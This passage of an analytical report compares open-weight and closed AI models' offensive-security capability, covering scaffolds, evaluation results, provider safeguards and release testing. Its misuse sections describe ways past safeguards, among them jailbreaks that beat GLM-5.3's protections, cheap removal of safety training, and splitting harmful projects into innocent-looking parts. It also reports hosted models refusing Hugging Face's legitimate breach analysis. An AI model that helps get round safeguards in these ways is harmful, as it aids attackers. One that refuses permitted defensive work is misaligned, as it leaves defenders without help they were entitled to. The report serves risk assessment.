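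Engineers working by hand had already reached about the same level as the automated search. In the results that Guo and colleagues collected, several open scaffolds scored between 49% and 54% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the automated search had mostly caught up with human engineers. The result still matters for people without those engineers' skills, although they could have downloaded one of the open scaffolds instead.

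Meta-Harness, the system with the high Terminal-Bench score, also searches for a scaffold design. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 13.5 points higher than Terminus 2, a simpler scaffold, and timed out in 7.9% of attempts, compared with 18.2% for Terminus 2. But a typical attempt used about 755,000 input tokens, while Terminus 2 used 79,000. Some of Meta-Harness's advantage may come from giving the model much more text, which makes each attempt more expensive for the user.

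Gundlach and colleagues expect companies to use increasing amounts of computing power to improve scaffolds. They think this is more likely to strengthen the largest AI companies than to help smaller competitors, though they call this speculation. Users of open-weight models can still copy any improved scaffold that developers publish.

Automated improvement, like repeated attempts, depends on checks that are quick and use few resources, so it suits programming much better than laboratory work or tasks whose success depends on how a person reacts.

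## How far behind are open-weight models when both sides have tools?

When an open-weight model and a closed one attempt the same tasks with similar tools, most of the difference in their scores comes from the weights and from how well the testers drew out each model's abilities. In security tests from 2026, the best open-weight models typically performed like closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap was wider on long tasks, and wider still when testers compared open-weight models with the strongest closed models available at the time.

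Running both models in the same scaffold isn't necessarily a fair comparison, because a scaffold that suits one may limit the other's performance, as OpenHands did with Kimi K3. Running each model in the best scaffold found for it reduces this problem, but some of the difference in scores may then come from the scaffolds.

### How testers turn scores into months

Testers usually estimate the lag by finding the oldest closed model that scores about as well as the open one, then counting the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

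An open-weight model can lag by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and a new closed model scores 90 in April. An open-weight model that scores 50 in June reached that score only four months later, but it is 40 points behind the best closed model. If open-weight models don't reach 90 until the following February, the lag at that score will be ten months.

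A lag also implies a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did considerably better than this trend predicted, so the ratio may have grown since then.

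### AISI's comparison of July 2026

The most detailed comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in security when it came out.

The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

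In the second part, the models attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Match on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
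| Lag on the short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Match on the network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on the network | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the 7-month figure describes only GLM-5.2. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models in security. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore longer than AISI's summary suggests.

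The result for short tasks seems fairly robust. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at all four levels of difficulty, although eight tasks are too few to say much about the hardest level. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks in its collection and a limit of 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

AISI treats the wider gap on the simulated network as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But a wider gap would be expected on a task with many steps, because small differences in reliability compound. If one model has a 98% chance of completing each step and another has a 95% chance, the first would finish 52% of its 32-step runs and the second 19%.

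A model may also stop because one step is too hard for it. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell from such records whether a model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning and acting over a long run. One way to find out would be to start a new run at the step where the model stalled, with everything it needs from the earlier steps. The model should then get further if the length of the run was the problem, but not if it lacked the skill.

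The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the differences were as follows:

- Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.
- Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

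Someone could buy about 71 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only if V4-Pro has some chance of completing the steps where it gets stuck. The prices are approximate, because AISI rented the open-weight models from companies other than their developers.

AISI made no special effort to find prompts or software that suited the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Someone who has the weights could also train the models further for security work. But the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. This helped all the models, but a real defence could lower some models' results more than others'.

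### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. The main results below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the more exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

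| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. At the highest level, the attacker can run any program on the target. The 41 flaws all date from after 2023.

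Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Kimi K3 may have been nearly as reliable as GPT-5.5, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would, by chance, complete at most one of ten runs about 15% of the time. But it was almost certainly less reliable than Mythos Preview, because a model with a true rate of 60% would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. Both closed models came out in April, about three months before Kimi K3.

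The ExploitBench gap looks much larger than three months of progress, partly because closed models improved so quickly. A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. If those scores are on the same scale, Kimi K3 was within 9 points of GPT-5.5 but 44 points behind the strongest models available in July.

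The ExploitBench result also suggests that open-weight models fall behind on difficult tasks, not just long ones. Developing one exploit is a narrower job than attacking a whole network, yet neither open-weight model completed any task to the highest level.

The Decoder offers a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness in security. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would include few examples of that work. A model trained on them might do well on general tests and poorly on exploits. This is plausible, but it depends on an allegation that the scores can't confirm. Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had done less security training than its American competitors.

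The institutes call their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall security ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. They switched off the provider's safeguards on the US models to compare what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

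### The lag in general ability and in security

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

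A lag of four months is consistent with a gap as large as the one between those two OpenAI models, which came out more than eight months apart. The lag depends on when closed models passed the open model's level, while the gap in points depends on how far they have moved since then. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was about five months behind by release date. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, almost 8 points more than Kimi.

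Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months and 7 points behind. By this measure, they had not been catching up, whereas AISI found that they had been catching up in security. The lag also varies with the type of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a visual reasoning test, based on photographs of furniture assembly, in which they were about seven months behind.

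Developers sometimes claim smaller gaps than independent testers find. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, which kept the answers out of the models' training data. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

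Lyptus Research estimated that open-weight models trail closed models by about 5.7 months in security work, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It also found that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag means that open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long as closed models could.

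In the same study, the token budget made a larger difference than that. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks about 3.1 hours long with a budget of 2 million tokens, and on tasks about 10.5 hours long with 10 million. If open-weight models benefit similarly, a fivefold increase in tokens could more than make up for a six-month lag, but a closed model given the same increase would be ahead again.

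### Evaluations since October 2026

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, estimates the gap for security alone. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had described GLM-5.3 as unusually capable in security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

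The starting point for counting back six to seven months matters because closed models improved so much in April. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement in August was January or February, before that improvement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with closed models from six to seven months before late October, which is March or April. By that count, an open-weight model may have matched at least some of the April improvement.

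The October estimate is longer than the four months AISI found on short tasks in July. Epoch AI and AISI used different sets of tests, so the lag may not have grown. But a longer lag would be unsurprising after a jump by closed models. In its analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, Epoch called Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol an apparent break in the trend. It concluded that the earlier lag of 4 to 7 months was a poor guide to when open-weight models would catch up with them.

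In November, the testing company Vals compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, with a model from DeepSeek. According to Mediafax, which summarises a report in *WIRED*, Vals built two simulations. In one, the models had to break into a company's network through its public website. In the other, they had to break into one company to reach another.

OpenAI's model completed about 81% of the objectives overall and DeepSeek's completed 73%. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21, a difference of 19 percentage points. If the overall figures are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model completed about 78% of the objectives in the easier one and OpenAI's completed 75%. The larger gap in the harder scenario fits AISI's finding that the gap widens as attacks become longer and more complicated.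 An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

Closed models have improved since AISI's July comparison, according to its newest test. For that test, AISI built a simulated company, Zero Energy, with much better protection than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted attack route (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

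The test still favoured the attacker in some ways. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had to switch off one important Windows protection, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models an easier start than intended. All the published results are for OpenAI models, so they don't directly show how an open-weight model would do.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used AISI's work to forecast that some open-weight models will be about as capable as GPT-6 Astra in security during 2027. He put the lag for open-weight models at four to six months, which would give a date between January and March 2027 if added to Astra's release in September 2026. Haigh's longer window is sensibly more cautious, because developers of open-weight models may not match a sudden improvement as quickly as they matched gradual ones.

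### Can a better scaffold make up for weaker weights?

AISI didn't look for the software that would suit open-weight models best, so a specialised scaffold might narrow the gap it measured. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with a scaffold and tools. Booz Allen sells security services to governments and benefits from concern about such attacks, but other researchers have measured large effects from specialised software.

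*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers each. With a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a target in only 3 of them. The models in these early tests pursued irrelevant goals, got commands wrong and filled their context with unhelpful output.

Incalmo, the researchers' own system, adds a layer between the model's plans and the network. The model chooses from five general kinds of action, and conventional software carries out the details. Other programs keep a record of what the model has learnt about the network and work out which options are open to it. With this layer, Sonnet 4 reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. (A network counted as a success if any of five runs reached a target. Sonnet 4 reached every target in only 9 of the 40.)

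Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to find out which mattered. Without the general actions, none of the ten models they tried succeeded in any of ten networks, even though the models could still choose from 19 specific actions. In a separate test on three networks, they kept the general actions but had a model carry out the details instead of the conventional software, and this version failed in all three. The software evidently supplied a skill that models of that generation lacked.

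The layer also made the choice of model less important. With it, each of the ten models succeeded in 6 to 9 of the ten networks. In one network, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 reached every target with the layer, while the larger Sonnet 4 obtained only one file without it.

But all ten of those models were closed. Singer and colleagues also tried open-weight models but got meaningful results only with closed ones. In their tests of older attack software, models from DeepSeek and the Llama 3 family didn't follow instructions and couldn't run commands correctly. Newer open-weight models are much better at both, as Kimi K3's progress through AISI's network shows, so the same layer, which is free to download, might help them considerably.

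The security company Hacktron tested open-weight and closed models in its own scaffold, which lets models read a program's code and write tests but gives them no internet access. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports results for eight models on Fider, an open-source web application whose maintainers had fixed 15 security flaws. The fixes appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs. For comparison, Hacktron also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

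| Model | Scaffold | Weighted score | Serious flaws found (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 89% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 77% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 77% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 69% | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 60% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 49% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 46% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 46% | 4 |
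| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 43% | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 20% | 2 |

DeepSeek V4 in Hacktron's scaffold beat GPT-5.5 in Codex by 20 points, so in this test better software more than made up for weaker weights. But GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 20 points when both ran in Hacktron's scaffold. Specialised software can let someone with open-weight models catch up with a competitor who uses ordinary software, but not necessarily with one who uses the same specialised software.

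These results come from a company testing its own product on one small application. The percentages make the differences look more precise than they are. The scores fit a 35-point system that gives five points for a critical flaw, three for a high-severity one and one for a medium one. A single critical flaw would change a score by 14 percentage points, and DeepSeek's deficit of 20 percentage points would amount to one critical flaw and two medium ones.

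Opus 4.8 did worse than two open-weight models and the older Sonnet 4.6. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that its safeguards interfered or that extra reasoning led it to discard real findings. If the safeguards were responsible, the result is weak evidence of what Opus's weights can do. AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing US models with the provider's safeguards off, which a security company without special access can't do.

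Combining open-weight models can also get more out of them. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro by itself was weaker than GLM-5.1, but it approached the targets differently, so the two together did better than either alone. A scaffold can use this difference by having both models try the same target, though this means running two models.

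### Where the help from a scaffold runs out

A scaffold can supply methods that people have already worked out. Incalmo's software carries out attacks using collections of known flaws, and Singer and colleagues left out previously undiscovered ones. When a network contains a known flaw, the model mainly has to decide what to do next, so a fairly weak model may be good enough.

The same software would help much less on a network like Zero Energy. The Astra models had to form hypotheses about how its protections worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which a library of known methods can't do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which in July had the best result on AISI's older networks according to The Decoder, never succeeded on Zero Energy. AISI says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve results there, but nobody has published a test of how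 much these would help an open-weight model.

Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest a similar limit. Although the test tells the model where the flaw is, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. Software could help it run more experiments and keep track of them, but the model would still need to invent the missing steps.

Good software doesn't correct every planning mistake either. With Incalmo, models sometimes stopped after reaching one target, although the system could have shown them routes to others. A developer could add a rule that makes the model check for remaining targets, much as Mingbird checks whether a small model has finished an office task. But such rules fix failures that somebody has already noticed, so they help less in situations the developer didn't foresee.

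A scaffold narrows the gap only if it helps the weaker model more than the stronger one. Researchers could measure this by running current open-weight and closed models on the same unfamiliar networks, each with and without a layer like Incalmo's. They could use networks with known flaws to measure how much of the lag free software can remove, and networks without known flaws to measure how much depends on the weights.

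## Does a hosted product's extra capability reach someone who wants to misuse it?

When AISI and CAISI compared American models with Kimi K3, they switched off the providers' safeguards. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the scores overstate what most people could get from the hosted products. A product's available capability is what its model and tools can do when nothing blocks them. Its usable capability is what a particular person can get from it, which depends on what they ask for and what the provider suspects about them.

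Providers train their models to refuse some requests and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. They also monitor activity, close accounts and check some customers' identities. These measures limit how much of a hosted product's capability people can misuse, but they don't constrain someone who runs a downloaded model with the same kinds of tools and removes its trained refusals.

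### A break-even calculation

As an invented example, suppose a hosted product can solve 60 of 100 harmful tasks, and an open-weight model with free tools can solve 35 of those 60. Each task takes one request, and the provider blocks a share b of requests, regardless of how hard the task is. The hosted product then solves 60 × (1 − b) tasks. It is more useful than the open-weight model to someone who wants to misuse it until b reaches about 42%, where both solve 35 tasks. For instance, the hosted product solves 42 tasks if the provider blocks 30% of requests, but only 30 if it blocks 50%.

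The break-even block rate changes if the provider blocks some tasks more often than others. A provider that blocks only the 25 tasks that the product can complete and the open-weight model can't removes the product's whole advantage with a block rate of 25%. If the blocks fall first on the 40 tasks that the product would have failed anyway, the provider has to block 65% to do the same.

Most real projects also take more than one request. If a project takes 20 requests and a single refusal ends it, the provider reaches the break-even point by blocking 2.7% of requests. A refused customer can usually try again, so the true figure would be higher.

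The calculation leaves out detection, which makes the hosted product less attractive to someone who wants to misuse it. A provider that notices misuse can close the account and give its records to the authorities. If each task carries a 5% chance of a ban, an account lasts 20 tasks on average, and the product solves about 12 of them even if it blocks nothing else. A downloaded model has no account to close, so a cautious misuser might choose it even when the hosted one rarely refuses.

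Other omitted factors make the hosted product more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. A person may be able to split a harmful project into parts that look innocent separately, which lowers the block rate. Dividing the work and combining the results takes knowledge of the subject, so this helps experts more than novices. Providers can respond by examining an account's requests together instead of one at a time.

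Someone who wants to misuse AI can also use both models, giving the open-weight one whatever the hosted product refuses. At the 42% break-even point, the hosted product solves 35 tasks and the open-weight model solves about 15 of the blocked ones, for a total of about 50, compared with 35 for either model alone. Using both adds nothing only if the provider blocks exactly the 25 tasks that the open-weight model can't do.

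### Blocking what other models can't do

Anthropic tries to do something similar with Claude Fable 5. In a post about the model's safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
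| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The high-risk category includes finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix it too. Under this rule, a better open-weight model changes what the hosted product should block, because it makes some of the hosted model's abilities less unusual.

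Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) also compares what a jailbreak provides with the tools an attacker already has. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. A jailbreak that did so today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

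The policy describes what Anthropic wants its classifiers to do, and they may not do it accurately. To sort requests this way, Anthropic has to know what other models can find, which changes with each release. The policy also covers only security. Separating ordinary from unusual help might be harder in biology, where testing how useful a model really is can take months of laboratory work.

### How often models refuse

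SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared open-weight and hosted models in 2026. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the security benchmark with it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in security and biology capability.

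For someone who submits tasks the way SaferAI did, Opus 4.7's block rate is far above the break-even point in the invented example, and GLM-5.2 is more useful despite being less capable. But the result doesn't show how often Opus would block a determined misuser, who might present the same work differently. Opus's refusal of every task on one benchmark also doesn't show how often it would refuse the individual steps of a longer project.

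Z.ai added more protection to its next model, GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, but the result covers only those techniques. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows its own defences well, so independent testers should repeat the comparison. The 64% figure for GLM-5.3 may be too low, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

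Refusals can also distort comparisons of ability, as they may have in Hacktron's test of Opus 4.8. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two American products were tested with their safeguards on, blocked requests might explain part of the difference.

### Misuse of hosted models

Hosted safeguards often fail too, and in the computer-based biology study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty despite them.

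Criminals and spies have also used hosted models in real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and drone manufacturers. Criminals who appeared to belong to the ShinyHunters collective took data from a software company within hours of breaking in. In another breach, the attackers reached the data of about 200 of the victim's customers.

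These people used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of the stronger Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on these models may have worked, but it may also be that Fable was on sale for only the last few months of the period, that access to Mythos was limited, or that Anthropic didn't notice some misuse.

The cases show that people who wanted to misuse capable hosted models were able to use them, sometimes for weeks. One attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim. Checking customers' identities does little to stop this, because the stolen key belongs to a legitimate customer.

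It is harder to tell how much the attackers gained from using Claude instead of an open-weight model. Anthropic notes that publicly available agent frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding that the espionage group GTG-1002 used in 2025. Since June, anyone using Opus 4.6 or an older Claude model could have switched to GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about as capable in security as Opus 4.6. Some attackers evidently still found the hosted product worth the risk of detection, perhaps because it was easier to set up. But those who had already switched would not appear in Anthropic's records, so its cases can't show which kind of model people who misuse AI prefer.

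Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run models are the greater danger. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that helps with many tasks could transform it even if it isn't the best at any of them. On this view, a fairly good model with no restrictions matters more than an excellent one that refuses. The argument is strongest for crimes that use known methods against poorly defended targets, and weaker for better-protected targets like AISI's Zero Energy network.

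### What blocking costs defenders

Safeguards can stop legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 breach. The company wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026).

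Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Its staff reconstructed the attack, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

Anthropic's policy for Fable lists log analysis and responding to an attack as benign, so refusals of this kind are mistakes by its own standard. They happen partly because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for earlier models.

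When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that 10 of every 1,000 security requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would block 9 harmful requests and about 50 legitimate ones. A wider margin might block the tenth harmful request, but it would also block more requests from defenders.

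Another organisation has reported the same problem as Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a newsletter article, describes how Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

These two cases don't show what share of defensive requests hosted products block. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which many companies lack. It advises others to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens.

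The breach has become part of a political argument about safeguards. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should do whatever Chinese models will do, according to another Fortune article (2026). Hugging Face, however, concluded that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

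The case is also poor evidence about whether safeguards stop attackers. According to Willison, the attack came from models OpenAI itself was running on a security benchmark, so no customer had got past a product's safeguards.

### Access for vetted users

A request to break into a network can look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a tester hired by the network's owner. A classifier can't reliably tell from the text who is asking or whether they have permission, so some providers reserve their strongest security functions for people or organisations they have vetted.

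In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number doesn't show how much safer the software became, because finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the update.

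OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, the model that Vals tested in November, to approved customers. Governments can also restrict access. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak affecting Fable's security safeguards. Fortune reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about the model's protections.

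A misuser who can't get into such a programme gains no capability from the restricted model and has to choose between the public version, with its blocks, and the best open-weight model. The programme still has to keep its approved accounts secure, since a stolen key would give an attacker the strongest functions and a trusted customer's identity.

Vetted access gives defenders an advantage only until an open-weight model catches up. AISI estimates that this has recently taken four to seven months in security. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 ended defenders' head start from Glasswing after about five months, because it too can build complete exploits by itself.

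Z.ai also began with vetted access, letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. But it planned to hold back the weights for just two weeks, which leaves little time to fix widely used software.

Z.ai objects to lasting restrictions. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument, because a downloadable model completed tasks that the hosted products refused. A vetting programme could have helped too, but only if Hugging Face had already joined or could have got approval during the attack, which unfolded over a weekend.

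## What should release tests and safeguards cover if capability depends on tools?

While Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3, it could still change the model or cancel the release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer do either, while other people keep improving the scaffolds and search tools the model can use. A developer that tests only on release day, with basic tools, may therefore approve a model that becomes dangerous months later with no change to its weights.

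*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI models. In 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

The weights also change as people fine-tune, merge and compress them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a release test covers only the original version, and that nobody has to test later versions before people use them. The developer doesn't know what safeguards those versions have or which tools people have connected to them. Removing the safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. A closed provider that offers fine-tuning can detect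 similar attacks and withdraw access.

An open release may also weaken the safeguards on other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, without being monitored by the closed models' providers. Testing only the open model's own abilities would miss this effect.

### Testing with future tools in mind

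A release test should estimate what a misuser could achieve with the weights, so it should give the model the tools a misuser could obtain. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss when it trained versions that didn't refuse requests and gave them a browser and a command line. Its experiments covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, two of the three categories OpenAI tracks. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside OpenAI but did not assess whether the company should release the weights.

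Testers could use the model's native scaffold, a popular free one and one built for the kind of misuse in question, such as Incalmo for network attacks. Gundlach and colleagues advise taking the best result, but the highest of several scores is partly luck. Testers can correct for this by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the model with it on another.

A model with search needs at least two tests: one that blocks published solutions, to measure what the model can work out with background reading, and one that blocks nothing, to measure what someone misusing the model would get. A third test with search off would show how much protection a search company could provide by refusing service.

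Testers should also try several token budgets and publish the results for each. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit. Testers should report success rates on the first attempt and with retries separately, because many real targets don't allow unlimited retries.

The computing for such a test can be cheap. At AISI's price of $46 per run, ten network attacks with GLM-5.2 in each of four scaffolds would cost about $1,840. Expert time is harder to find, since tuning scaffolds can take an engineer weeks. A public institute could reduce this work by maintaining scaffolds for many developers to use.

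Even a thorough test covers only the tools available when it is run, so the result needs a margin for later ones. One way to estimate the margin is to rerun an older model with newer software. The improved scaffold in *Darwin Gödel Machine* raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a fourfold increase in the odds (from 1:4 to 1:1). If a new model's odds also rose fourfold, a score of 5% would become about 17%, and 40% would become about 73%.

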